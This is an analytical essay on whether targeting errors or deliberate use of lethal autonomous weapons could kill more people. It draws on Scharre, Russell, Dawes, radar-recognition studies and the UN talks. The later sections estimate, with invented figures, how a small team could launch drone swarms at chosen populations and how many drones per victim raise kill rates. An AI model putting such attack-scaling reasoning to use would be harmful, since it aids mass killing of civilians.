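# Errors and intent in automated targeting: which could kill more people?

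## How targeting software chooses, and what the dispute is about

Automated targeting is the use of software to find and choose the people or objects that a military force attacks. Some of this software only proposes targets, and an officer orders each strike. Other software is built into a weapon that, once a person switches it on, picks and attacks a target without further orders. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, and campaigners and newspapers call them killer robots. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2013, mostly as a question of law. A narrower dispute within that discussion is whether a mistake or an order is the more likely cause if automated targeting ever kills thousands of people who should have lived. The answer depends a good deal on how the software picks a target.

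### From sensor to attack

*UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) describes weapons that use software to identify a target in data from cameras, radar or heat sensors, then fire without a person's approval or review. Suppose a small armed drone is circling above a road at dusk to find and attack armed fighters. Its camera records a man with something long and metallic on his shoulder. Software separates the man from the background and follows him from frame to frame. A classifier, a program that sorts sensor data into categories, then compares his image with patterns from thousands of labelled training pictures and returns a score for "armed fighter", say 0.74. Whether the drone attacks depends on a threshold that somebody set before take-off. It attacks if the threshold is 0.70 but flies on if it is 0.80.

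Targeting software could give a man a score of 0.74 whether he is holding a rifle or a length of pipe. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used a similar case as his example of a hard one in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He thought that a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy the laws of war, but that one that must tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

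People chose the training pictures, the category, the threshold, the road and the hour, but nobody decided to kill that man in particular. His selection also depended on information from the camera that none of them had. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares this to a chess program. Programmers write the rules for choosing a move, but the program chooses each move because the game soon reaches positions that no one has seen before.

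A score of 0.74 measures how closely the man resembles the training pictures. It does not mean there is a 74% chance that he is a fighter. The share of men with that score who are fighters depends on how well the developers matched scores to outcomes, and on who uses the road.

Suppose that 1,000 people use it, 100 of them fighters and 900 civilians. With invented but plausible scores, the choice of threshold works out like this:

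| Threshold | Fighters marked (of 100) | Civilians marked (of 900) | Civilians as a share of everyone marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 9 | 13% |
| 0.70 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.50 | 95 | 180 | 65% |

As the threshold drops, the false positive rate, the share of non-targets that the classifier wrongly marks as targets, rises from 1% to 5% to 20%. The first cut in the threshold adds 20 fighters and 36 civilians to the list, and the second adds 15 fighters and 135 civilians. These figures are made up, but a lower threshold can only add people, because everyone who scores above 0.90 also scores above 0.70. The people it adds come from the middle band of scores, where a rifle and a pipe look much the same at dusk. Moving the threshold only trades missed fighters against dead civilians, whereas a better camera or classifier would leave fewer people in that band.

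The base rate matters as much. This is the share of real targets among all the people or objects that a system examines, and on the first road it is 10%. Send the same drone, with its threshold at 0.90, to a road where only 10 people in 1,000 are fighters. It now marks 6 fighters and about 10 civilians, although nothing in the software has changed. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of real targets that the classifier marks and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of civilians among the people marked is

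*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*].

A commander who knows *h* and *f* from the developer's tests also needs at least a rough estimate of *b* to predict how many of the people the drone attacks will be civilians. The values of *h* and *f* also hold only in conditions like those of the tests. Engineers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift, such as snow on the road or a harvest during which many people carry long-handled tools on their shoulders.

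Russell remarks that a weapon that works 80% of the time is perfectly adequate by military standards, and that an army worried about failure could send three instead of one. If the three fail independently, all of them miss the target less than 1% of the time. But sending three drones also gives the man with the pipe three chances of being scored wrongly.

### Where the person stands

A decision-support system lists or ranks possible targets, but people order the attack, often with a separate weapon. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which marks possible targets in imagery and other data.

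An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy is the usual example. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) describes it as a loitering missile that detects and destroys a certain type of radar, whether the radar is on a military base or on the roof of a school. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, the definition does not require artificial intelligence, and a weapon can select a target by matching a few preset characteristics.

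Other arrangements fall between the two and keep a person involved in the decision to fire. Under human approval ("human in the loop"), a person must authorise each attack. Taranis, a British prototype combat drone, could search for and locate enemies by itself but, according to Heyns, could attack only with authorisation from mission command. Under human supervision ("human on the loop"), the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. The close-in guns that defend ships and bases against missiles can work this way. Horowitz explains that an operator normally picks out each incoming missile or aircraft and fires. When too many arrive at once, the operator turns on an automatic mode in which the computer aims and fires, but the operator can still override it.

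The same gun can be switched from human control of each shot to human supervision, so the labels describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. A weapon under human supervision is still autonomous unless it waits for approval before firing. Heyns argued that a supervisor who lacks the time or information to intervene is out of the loop in practice, regardless of the official procedure.

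The definition of an autonomous weapon remains blurred at the edges. A pilot who fires the American AMRAAM missile usually cannot see the target, and the missile finds it with its own radar, but the AMRAAM does not count as autonomous because the pilot chose what to shoot at. Horowitz observes that if homing in on a target counted as selecting it, autonomous weapons would date from the Second World War. States did not agree on a definition until September 2026, and it is not binding. The text, as quoted in the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons, able to function together, that can identify, select and engage a target with force and without human intervention.

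Despite the volume of reporting, it is hard to establish what autonomous weapons do in combat in late 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, from September, describes growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to "growing reports" of deployment, and InfoCom relays press accounts that Russia and Ukraine are testing fleets of autonomous drones. None of the three identifies an attack in which a weapon chose its own target. One reason, according to Anews, is that public information does not always establish how far people took part in an attack. A film of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot steered the drone, software followed a truck that the pilot had picked, or software picked the truck. There is good evidence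 that armies are building more autonomous functions into their weapons, but it is not publicly known which of those functions have killed people without a human choosing the target.

### Mass harm and three kinds of wrongful killing

The dispute is about mass harm, which here means thousands of deaths or more from one connected set of attacks. A software fault, an order or a standing policy may connect the attacks, which may take an hour or a year. Many unrelated errors in different wars do not add up to mass harm, however bad each one is.

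The example of the man on the road is still the easiest way to see how wrongful killings differ. Suppose the drone kills him and he was carrying a pipe.

Perhaps the tests had shown almost no mistakes of this kind, and dust on the lens pushed the civilian's score over the targeting threshold. This is an unintended engagement, because nobody meant to attack a civilian or had reason to expect it.

Perhaps the commander had read the test results, knew that about one civilian in twenty would score above 0.70, and chose 0.70 anyway because 0.90 let too many fighters through. This is a tolerated error, a wrongful attack of a kind that commanders foresaw and accepted. It differs from collateral damage, some of which the laws of war allow. The rule of proportionality weighs expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and it usually concerns bystanders near a real target.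 The drone aimed at the man with the pipe, so he was not a bystander, and the rule that applies to him is distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians. Heyns concluded that a weapon that cannot "reliably" tell civilians from fighters is unlawful, but he put no number on "reliably", as anyone who sets a threshold must.

The operator may instead have entered every man on the road as a target. In that case the killing was intended, and the pipe made no difference. Russell describes a similar case, in which someone programs a swarm of small drones to kill a city's entire male population aged 12 to 60, or everyone of a particular ethnicity or religion.

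A witness on the road could not tell these cases apart, because they differ in what the people behind the weapon knew and wanted. Any surviving evidence of this is in test reports, settings and orders. The middle case is hard to classify as either error or intent, because the software misidentified the man but the commander knew its error rate.

The terms used in the debate can obscure the difference between errors and intended killings. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, defines a failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) treats control as the ability to predict what the system will do and to correct it when it goes wrong. This definition suits his purpose, which is safety, but by this standard a swarm that carries out a massacre exactly as ordered has not failed, and its operator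 has excellent control. Anyone who looks only for failures will therefore miss intended killings, while a campaign against people who use these weapons to murder can just as easily overlook technical faults, such as a bad lens.

### How the dispute began

Accidents came first in the public argument. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the first in a series of papers against fully autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. One of its examples was a child with a toy gun whom a robot takes for a fighter. Russell met the same example in February 2013, in an email that asked him to support a new campaign against killer robots. (His essay has the UN report inspiring *Losing Humanity*. The order was the reverse, since Heyns's report of April 2013 cites *Losing Humanity* in its footnotes.)

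Heyns asked states for national moratoria, and they debated his report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, this was their first discussion of the subject in any international forum. His report outlined most of what people have argued since. He warned that unlikely errors "can still be catastrophic" and that governments could use such weapons to terrorise their own populations, but he granted that robots would not kill out of revenge, panic or fear.

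Campaigners then pressed for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members agreed to hold them in November 2013, and delegates from 87 countries met in Geneva for four days in May 2014, according to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge*. The main point of agreement was that people should keep "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*. Accidental targeting of civilians was one of the main concerns that led to the meeting. Russell later called this focus "a strategic mistake". The talks have continued since. In November 2026 the members gave a group of experts two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews'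 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

People who have followed the question hold three main positions. Some, drawing on Scharre, think error could kill more people because one fault could make large numbers of identical weapons attack the wrong people before anyone can stop them. Others, including Russell, think intent could kill more because cheap weapons that need no human supervision would let a few people order a massacre. A third group, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, doubts both views and holds that machines free of rage, revenge and fatigue could kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

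## The case that errors are the greater danger

The case that errors are the greater danger rests on repetition, since a program that mistakes a pipe for a rifle can do so in every weapon that carries a copy. Most of the argument comes from Scharre, who in 2016 set out what determines how much harm a failing weapon can do, and James Dawes, a specialist in human rights. Dawes went further in *UN fails to agree on ‘killer robot’ ban* (2022), where he claimed that errors could wipe out whole cities. Scharre compares weapons that choose their own targets with similar weapons that wait for approval, and Dawes lists misidentification first among four dangers without calling it the worst. Neither weighs accidents against massacres, but their work helps with that comparison because it gives a way to estimate how large an accident could become.

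### Damage potential

Scharre splits a weapon's risk into the probability that it fails and its damage potential, which is the harm it can do before anyone corrects the failure. Damage potential depends on hazard, which comes from the weapon's warhead, the kind of target and where it is used. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that carries a taser, and a weapon that targets people is more dangerous to civilians than one that targets radars. Damage potential also depends on how long people take to intervene, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can go. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if neither needs approval to attack.

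A simple formula follows from Scharre's list, though he doesn't give one himself. If a drone attacks *r* times an hour, *t* hours pass before someone stops it, and it carries *m* missiles, it can make at most *rt* or *m* wrong attacks, whichever is smaller. If the drone above the road carries four missiles and finds a target every ten minutes, a supervisor who needs half an hour to notice the error and call it off will be too late to prevent three attacks. If the enemy jams the radio link, the supervisor can't call it off, and it can make all four. Multiplying the number of wrong attacks by the deaths each one causes accounts for the hazard.

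If an army has 2,000 of these drones in the air, they all have the same fault, and 8,000 missiles might hit the wrong people. Scharre argues that because a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in the others of its type, armies must add up the damage that all the weapons of that type operating at the same time could do.

### One seeker in four weapons

To show what autonomy adds, Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars. Two exist, and two are hypothetical drones. All four could use the same targeting program and the same seeker, the part that detects a radar and steers the weapon towards it.

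| Weapon | Who picks the radar | Time in the air | Wrong attacks if the seeker fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Operator | About 4.5 minutes | One per launch, near the intended target |
| Harpy | Software | Over 2.5 hours | One per launch, anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that waits for approval | Remote controller | Hours | One per approval |
| Drone that does not wait | Software | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | One for every missile aboard |

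If the seeker mistakes a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar, a HARM will hit the transmitter only if it lies in the small area the seeker covers while switched on. A Harpy has the same weakness but searches for hours, so it is more likely to come across a transmitter. Its operator can stop launching more but may be unable to recall those already in the air. The controller of the first drone may approve one bad target, then see what happened and refuse the next, while the second drone keeps attacking until it has no missiles left.

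The seeker is equally unreliable in all four weapons. The HARM is safer because it has fewer chances to go wrong, and because a person decides whether to fire each one. Someone about to fire a HARM at a known radar can also check whether the radar is among houses, while someone launching a Harpy can only judge the likely harm from attacks on radars across the whole area. A Harpy can hit at most one wrong target, but that hit may kill many people.

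### One fault in every copy

Scharre sees the variety of human mistakes as a protection against mass failure, because thousands of soldiers along a front are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. If a thousand sentries each saw a man with a pipe at dusk, some would fire and some would not, whereas a thousand copies of one classifier would all give the same picture the same score. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, and that a single human mistake can kill many.

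Suppose an army launches 10,000 weapons, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a way that makes it attack the wrong person. If the failures are independent, 10 weapons will fail on average, and the chance that more than 20 fail is less than 0.2%.

Now suppose instead that the 0.1% comes from one flaw in the shared software, which a rare condition triggers in every weapon at once. This is a common-mode failure, one fault that makes many identical systems fail in the same way. All 10,000 weapons fail in one launch out of 1,000, and none fail in the rest. The average is still 10 failures per launch, so a commander who asked only for the average would see no difference between the two fleets. The second fleet would even look safer for a long time, because its first 600 launches would more likely than not pass without a failure.

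Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If *N* weapons each fail with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), then the variance of the number of failures is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of failures usually is from its average. It is about 3 if failures are independent. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 32, because each weapon's failures are slightly correlated with those of 9,999 others. Full correlation raises it to about 316, although that figure doesn't show the actual pattern, which is long periods with no failures and then the failure of all 10,000 weapons at once.

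Complex software almost certainly contains some shared flaws. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most of them may never matter, but some will have the same effect on every aircraft. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers knew about the line, but their tests had not revealed its effect on the software.

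The probability of a disaster is much harder to estimate. Scharre recalls that when Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, and its managers at about 1 in 100,000. An army's estimate for a new kind of weapon could easily be off by as much. The 0.1% in the example is only an assumption.

The contrast with people is also less sharp than Scharre makes it, because soldiers share orders, training and intelligence reports. A false report that the fighters in a district dress as farmers could lead hundreds of soldiers to make the same mistake. Still, some of them would probably hesitate, and others would stop once they saw whom they had killed. Copies of a program do not differ in this way unless somebody designs them to.

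### Software that works as designed

Dawes compares the difference between human and algorithmic error to the difference between mailing a letter and tweeting. He argues that if one targeting algorithm ran across a whole continent, its misidentifications could dwarf those of individual people. His main image, which he credits to Scharre, is a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger. The gunner can break the ammunition belt or point the gun somewhere safe, but an autonomous weapon has no gunner. The comparison suits a drone with many missiles better than a single-use drone, which can make only one mistaken strike because the strike destroys it. If ten thousand single-use drones shared a fault, each could still make one mistaken strike.

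Dawes adds that a weapon need not be defective to make many errors. He cites a neural network for Pittsburgh hospitals that treated asthma as lowering the risk from pneumonia. The usual explanation is that doctors gave asthma patients more intensive care, so fewer of them died. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that relied on the network might have sent home the patients who most needed care. He also mentions an Amazon tool for ranking job candidates that systematically marked women down. Neither program had malfunctioned, and each applied what it had learned to everyone it assessed. Dawes says the makers of such systems often do not know what causes the errors, which makes them hard to correct.

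The formula from the road example can show how this might happen in a war. Imagine 10,000 single-use drones, each of which searches until its software marks someone as a combatant and then kills that person. The software marks 90% of combatants and 2% of civilians. Assume every drone eventually finds a target and no two pick the same one.

| Share of people present who are combatants | False positive rate | Civilians among the 10,000 killed | People examined before the last drone attacks |
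|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3,000 (30%) | 156,000 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 8,200 (82%) | 410,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 8,100 (81%) | 43,000 |

The drones and their software are the same in all three rows. In the second row most of the combatants have left, perhaps because they heard the drones were coming. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a label shift, in which the mix of categories changes but each category looks as it did before. In the third row the mix is the same as in the first, but snow, low sun or something else has changed the pictures, and the classifier now mistakes ten times as many civilians for combatants. This kind of change in the pictures is a covariate shift.

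The label shift kills thousands more civilians only because the drones keep searching until they find targets. If each fleet had to stop after examining 100,000 people, it would kill 1,900 civilians in the first row and 1,990 in the second, because the false positive rate applies to nearly the same number of civilians. A time limit or a smaller search area would therefore remove most of the extra danger. Neither would help much with the other kind of shift, in the third row. There the classifier would mark 19,000 civilians among the 100,000 people, far more than the number of drones. The drones would also find their targets after examining about a quarter as many people as in the first row, which leaves less time for anyone to notice the problem.

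A commander who knew the figures in the first row could have predicted that about 3,000 civilians would die. Those deaths would be tolerated errors, and so would most of the deaths in the second row if the commander had a fair idea of how few combatants remained. In the third row, however, the commander would have expected 3,000 civilian deaths from the test results, when the true number was 8,100. The argument that error is the greater danger therefore depends heavily on whether classifiers get this much worse in conditions their makers did not expect.

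### Recognition in unfamiliar places

Published tests show that they can, at least when the targets are vehicles. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) flew a drone with synthetic aperture radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. This radar builds a picture of the ground from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. The researchers tested ten recognition methods, first on pictures taken in the same conditions as the training pictures and then with one condition changed. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that the methods named correctly. Guessing would be right about 2.5% of the time. ConvNeXt is a general-purpose image network, and SARATR-X is a network trained on radar pictures beforehand.

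| What differed from training | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of the ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Scene | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| Height angle of the view | 43.1 | 39.9 | 43.1 |
| Side of the vehicle in view | 21.1 | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation of the radio waves | 83.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

In the test with new scenes, the programs were trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on vehicles in a city, a factory and a wood. In the wood, ConvNeXt was right 4.2% of the time and SARATR-X 2.7%. Changes to the radar itself reduced accuracy much less. Accuracy fell most when the place or the angle changed, and both changes would be hard to avoid when using a weapon in a moving war.

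Part of the reason is that the programs had learned to recognise the ground. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the vehicle in each picture and tested whether a network could still identify it. In familiar scenes the network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% when it had the whole picture, because the vehicles had stood in particular spots and the network could identify them from the ground. Relying on the ground made recognition less accurate in new scenes. A network that had scored 96.8% on its training scenes scored 22.8% on new ones, but 30.8% when Shaya hid everything except the vehicle.

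The same thing happens with military targets. MSTAR, a collection of radar images from the 1990s, shows ten types of military vehicle on grass and has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on it. The network still scored 73.3% when the vehicle and most of its surroundings were hidden, leaving only a thin frame of grass. Shaya also cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60% when researchers replaced the ground in the test images. An army that bought a classifier because it scored 99% would know little about how it would perform on different ground.

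Another of his experiments tested the effect of gaps in a program's training. He trained networks on pictures of 30 vehicle types from two heights and 10 other types from only one, then tested all 40 from the height at which the 10 were missing. At the largest difference in viewing angle, 45 degrees, the networks correctly named only 9.0% of the pictures of those 10 types and mistook 89.5% for one of the other 30. Networks trained without pictures of any type from the test height did better, at 22.4%, so adding pictures of most types from that height had made the networks worse at recognizing the rest.

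A weapon might misidentify a civilian lorry as a known military one. Shaya describes the network's mistakes as confident, but his experiment counted only which name the network chose, not how confident it was, and the network could not answer "unknown". The experiment shows which wrong names a program picks when it has to choose. A weapon that could answer "unknown" might make fewer of these mistakes.

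ConvNeXt's error rate rose about twentyfold in a new place, from 4% to over 83%, so the tenfold rise in the swarm example is plausible. But none of the figures above is a false positive rate for combatants. The programs had to tell 40 vehicles apart, and confusing two makes of van would not matter if neither was a target. A shift can also make a classifier miss real targets, which is bad for the army but spares people. It remains unclear whether a classifier of people would get worse by as much, and whether it would make more false positives or miss more targets.

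The networks that failed in the city did very well when their training included pictures from the city, so an army can prevent much of the damage if it knows where it will fight and can collect pictures there first. But more training data does not always help. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) describes tests of off-the-shelf programs on military targets in ordinary camera images. Extra training on civilian drone pictures modestly improved the programs when the camera looked down from the air but made them worse when it was on the ground. The study does not settle what level of performance would be reasonable in military use, because that depends so much on the situation.

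### What would limit the deaths

If each drone destroys itself to kill one person, a fleet cannot kill more people than the number of drones launched, however bad the software is. To kill thousands of people by mistake, an army must first send out thousands of these drones with permission to attack people. Scharre doubts that armies need autonomous weapons against people at all, because attackers on foot move slowly enough for a person to approve each shot. Larger warheads raise this limit on deaths, since one explosion can kill a whole family or everyone on a bus.

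People may also notice the error in time to stop some of the launches. Suppose the army in the third row launches its 10,000 drones in waves of 500, one wave an hour, and needs three hours to learn that something is wrong. By then it will have launched 1,500 drones and killed about 1,200 civilians, far fewer than the 8,100 it would kill by launching them all. But an army that wants to overwhelm air defences has a reason to launch everything at once, and then the first reports of dead civilians come too late to change anything.

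A program could in principle flag the problem itself by declining to attack when its confidence is low, but shifts also affect how reliable that confidence is. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes non-military tests of programs that may decline to answer difficult cases. The tests used digitally degraded photographs, and medical images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. As the images became less like the training data, the programs became worse at picking out the cases they should decline, and the study calls them "over-confidently wrong". Scharre mentions an older example in which neural networks classified patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence.

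Estimates of a program's overall error rate have a similar weakness. It is often impossible to identify the dead after an attack, so engineers would like to estimate errors from the program's own scores. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines one such method for radar detectors. The method worked fairly well in conditions close to those in training, but it increasingly understated errors as conditions became less similar, which is when accurate estimates matter most. Engineers can also run a separate monitor to detect unfamiliar data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is a poor test of these monitors, because a small aircraft has limited computing power and may need an answer quickly. A slower monitor increases *t* in the formula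 for damage potential.

Many faults would not lead to wrong attacks. The F-22s over the Pacific lost their computers, and a drone in that state would fall into the sea without attacking anyone. A fleet could kill thousands of civilians by accident only if its drones flew, searched, followed people and detonated properly but chose the wrong targets. If nine out of ten shared faults ground the fleet or make it miss, the chance of disaster in the earlier example drops from 1 in 1,000 launches to 1 in 10,000.

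Scharre would reply that small chances add up. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on its own side may sound safe, but the Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003 had perhaps millions of chances to do so, and at that rate a major campaign could see hundreds of such errors. The arithmetic is right, but hundreds of separate errors over weeks leave people time to react between one and the next. Identical software creates a different danger, that everything in a single launch goes wrong together. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 per launch, the chance of it happening at least once in 1,000 launches is still nearly 10%, unless somebody finds the flaw first.

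### What destroying a city would take

Scharre warns of significant civilian casualties, armies killing large numbers of their own soldiers, and escalating crises. He gives no death toll and thinks autonomous weapons would almost certainly be less hazardous than nuclear ones. Dawes writes that the kind of errors that trouble Google and Amazon could lead to "the elimination of whole cities". Dawes's claim requires several assumptions that Scharre's does not.

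In the worst row of the table, 10,000 drones kill about 8,100 civilians, which is less than 1% of a city of a million. Killing most of the city by error would take around a hundred times as many drones, or much bigger warheads. The classifier would also have to mark nearly everyone. At a false positive rate of 20%, it marks a fifth of the civilians, and sending more drones past the others would not change that unless their scores changed. The error would also have to continue while people loaded and launched hundreds of thousands of weapons, even though reports from the city would be reaching them.

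Dawes's civilian examples do not supply these things. They show that one program can make the same mistake about a great many people. But those mistakes are known because somebody found them, and in a war somebody would have to find them within hours.

Elsewhere in the article, Dawes says he expects states to compete to build autonomous weapons that can carry chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear arms. A single weapon with a nuclear warhead could destroy a city by choosing the wrong target once, without a large fleet or a shared fault. The danger would then come mainly from giving software control of the warhead, and little from running copies of one program on cheap weapons.

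A small error might also start a large war. Scharre describes an autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis that attacks a legitimate enemy target when its operators did not want to fight. The other side cannot tell that the attack was a mistake, and its own automated weapons may fire back before anyone can explain. He calls the result a "flash war". Such a war could destroy cities, and it is the easiest way for a modest fault to kill an enormous number of people. But most of the deaths would come later, from attacks that commanders ordered because they believed they were at war, so it is hard to attribute them only to targeting errors.

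Hacking is even harder to classify as error or intent. Scharre includes it among the causes of failure, since a hacked weapon no longer does what its operators intend, and he notes that enemies would have strong reasons to try it. A hacker who found a flaw in every copy of a program could choose when and where to trigger it, without waiting for a rare condition to set it off. For the army that launched the weapons, this would be the worst kind of common-mode failure. But the hacker would have intended those deaths, so counting them as accidents makes error look more dangerous than it is.

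## The case that deliberate use is the greater danger

Whoever owns an army's drones can turn them on a crowd by entering it as the target, while a hacker would first have to find a flaw in their software. Russell has argued since 2015 that deliberate attacks are the main danger of autonomous weapons. His argument assumes that the weapons work, so making them more reliable does not answer it.

### Numbers without soldiers

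In *Robots in war* (January 2016), Russell compares autonomous weapons with rifles. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and supporting those soldiers takes more or less a whole state. A few people can buy and program a million autonomous weapons. Computer scientists call a system scalable if adding hardware is enough to make it do more. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell gives the example of Google, which answers billions of queries a day by running more computers, without hiring billions of people.

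Piloted drones don't scale in this way, because flying 10,000 at once takes something like 10,000 pilots. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn considers it infeasible to give each attacking drone an operator once a swarm reaches tens or hundreds of thousands. If weapons don't need operators, the main limit is money. Russell told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that one person or a small group could launch "as many weapons as they can afford".

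The software can also select which of the people it finds to attack. Russell told the Lords that this would make swarms much more useful than nuclear weapons, because an attacker could choose victims by ethnicity, gender or age and would not leave a radioactive wasteland. A conqueror usually wants a city's buildings and factories intact. Russell said on the podcast that an attacker could use a swarm to control a city the size of New York by killing a small, chosen part of its population and keeping the swarm there as a threat. He wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the killing could also grow from ten people to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing a line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear bomb.

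"A few people" may still mean dozens, because somebody has to store, charge, load, transport and launch the drones. Suppose a team of four can prepare 200 small drones in a day. Twenty people could then prepare 10,000 in ten days. These numbers are invented, but even if the work took ten times as many people, the attack would need 200, far fewer than 10,000 riflemen.

A deliberate attack could kill more people than an accident because it could go on longer, even if it killed no more people per drone. If 80% of 10,000 single-use drones work, a deliberate attack kills about 8,000 people, roughly as many as the worst accident in the earlier swarm example. But an army that had made a mistake would hold back any drones it had not yet launched once it learned that civilians had died. A commander who wanted those civilians dead would have no reason to stop, and could order more drones when the first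 10,000 ran out.

### Why Russell turned away from accidents

Russell came to think, for several reasons, that the campaign's focus on accidents was a strategic mistake. He still regards accidental killings of civilians and wars started by false alarms as real concerns.

Recognition software keeps improving, which weakens arguments against automated weapons that are based on their mistakes. Supporters can then cite accuracy as a reason to build the weapons, and some already claim a moral duty to build machines that would harm fewer civilians.

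Arguments about accuracy also tend to assume that armies will use autonomous weapons the way they now use soldiers or piloted drones. Russell compares this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. If a new weapon kills half as many civilians per attack but armies make three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half. He also finds it inconsistent to claim that the trained soldiers of "civilized nations" break the rules of war so often that robots would do better, while trusting dictators and terrorists never to use robots to break those rules. These are fair objections to the view that accuracy settles the matter, but they do not show how common the worst uses would be.

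Another reason is that Russell doubted that appeals to morality and honour would persuade governments, so when he addressed the Geneva talks in 2015 he appealed to their self-interest. He modelled his argument on the one against biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would make the United States less safe and renounced them in 1969. Russell made the same case about small autonomous weapons, but the American and British delegates disliked it, he suspects because they wanted to keep a military advantage. He calls the assumption that only one's own forces and their allies will have the new weapons the "sole ownership fallacy".

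The comparison with biological weapons is imperfect because they were hard to use in battle, as Russell acknowledges, so the United States gave up little by renouncing them. Drones have been central to Ukraine's defence, and an army that relies on them will be much harder to persuade to renounce them. Russell also points out that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned it.

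His phrase "strategic mistake" is about what campaigners should emphasise. He does not estimate how likely a massacre is, or compare the expected deaths from massacres and accidents. He also told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that launching a weapon known to be unable to tell civilians from combatants would be a deliberate decision to use an indiscriminate weapon. By that standard, many tolerated errors would count as deliberate. But a commander who accepts 3,000 civilian deaths to kill 7,000 fighters still differs from one who wants the 3,000 dead, because the first would have reason to use a better classifier if he had one.

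### Who benefits from better accuracy

Russell told the Lords that a self-driving car needs "eight 9s of reliability", or 99.999999%, while a weapon typically has one, or 90%, "if that". At his lower figure of 80%, with three weapons sent after each victim and independent failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, or 99.2%.

An attacker who sent three drones after each of 10,000 people would kill all but about 80 of them. Sending the same 30,000 drones after 30,000 different people would kill about 24,000. Sending three drones per person therefore makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants particular people dead.

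The 99.2% also depends on the drones failing independently. Suppose half of the 20% failure rate comes from something that stops all three drones at once, such as a locked door. The chance of killing the victim then drops to about 90%, so shared failures would save some of the victims of a massacre.

Neither figure accounts for the harm of hitting the wrong person. A lawful army has to keep false positives low, even if some fighters escape. Someone who wants to kill everyone on the road has no false positives to avoid, because everyone there is a target. The drone only has to find people, which is much easier than working out which of them are fighting.

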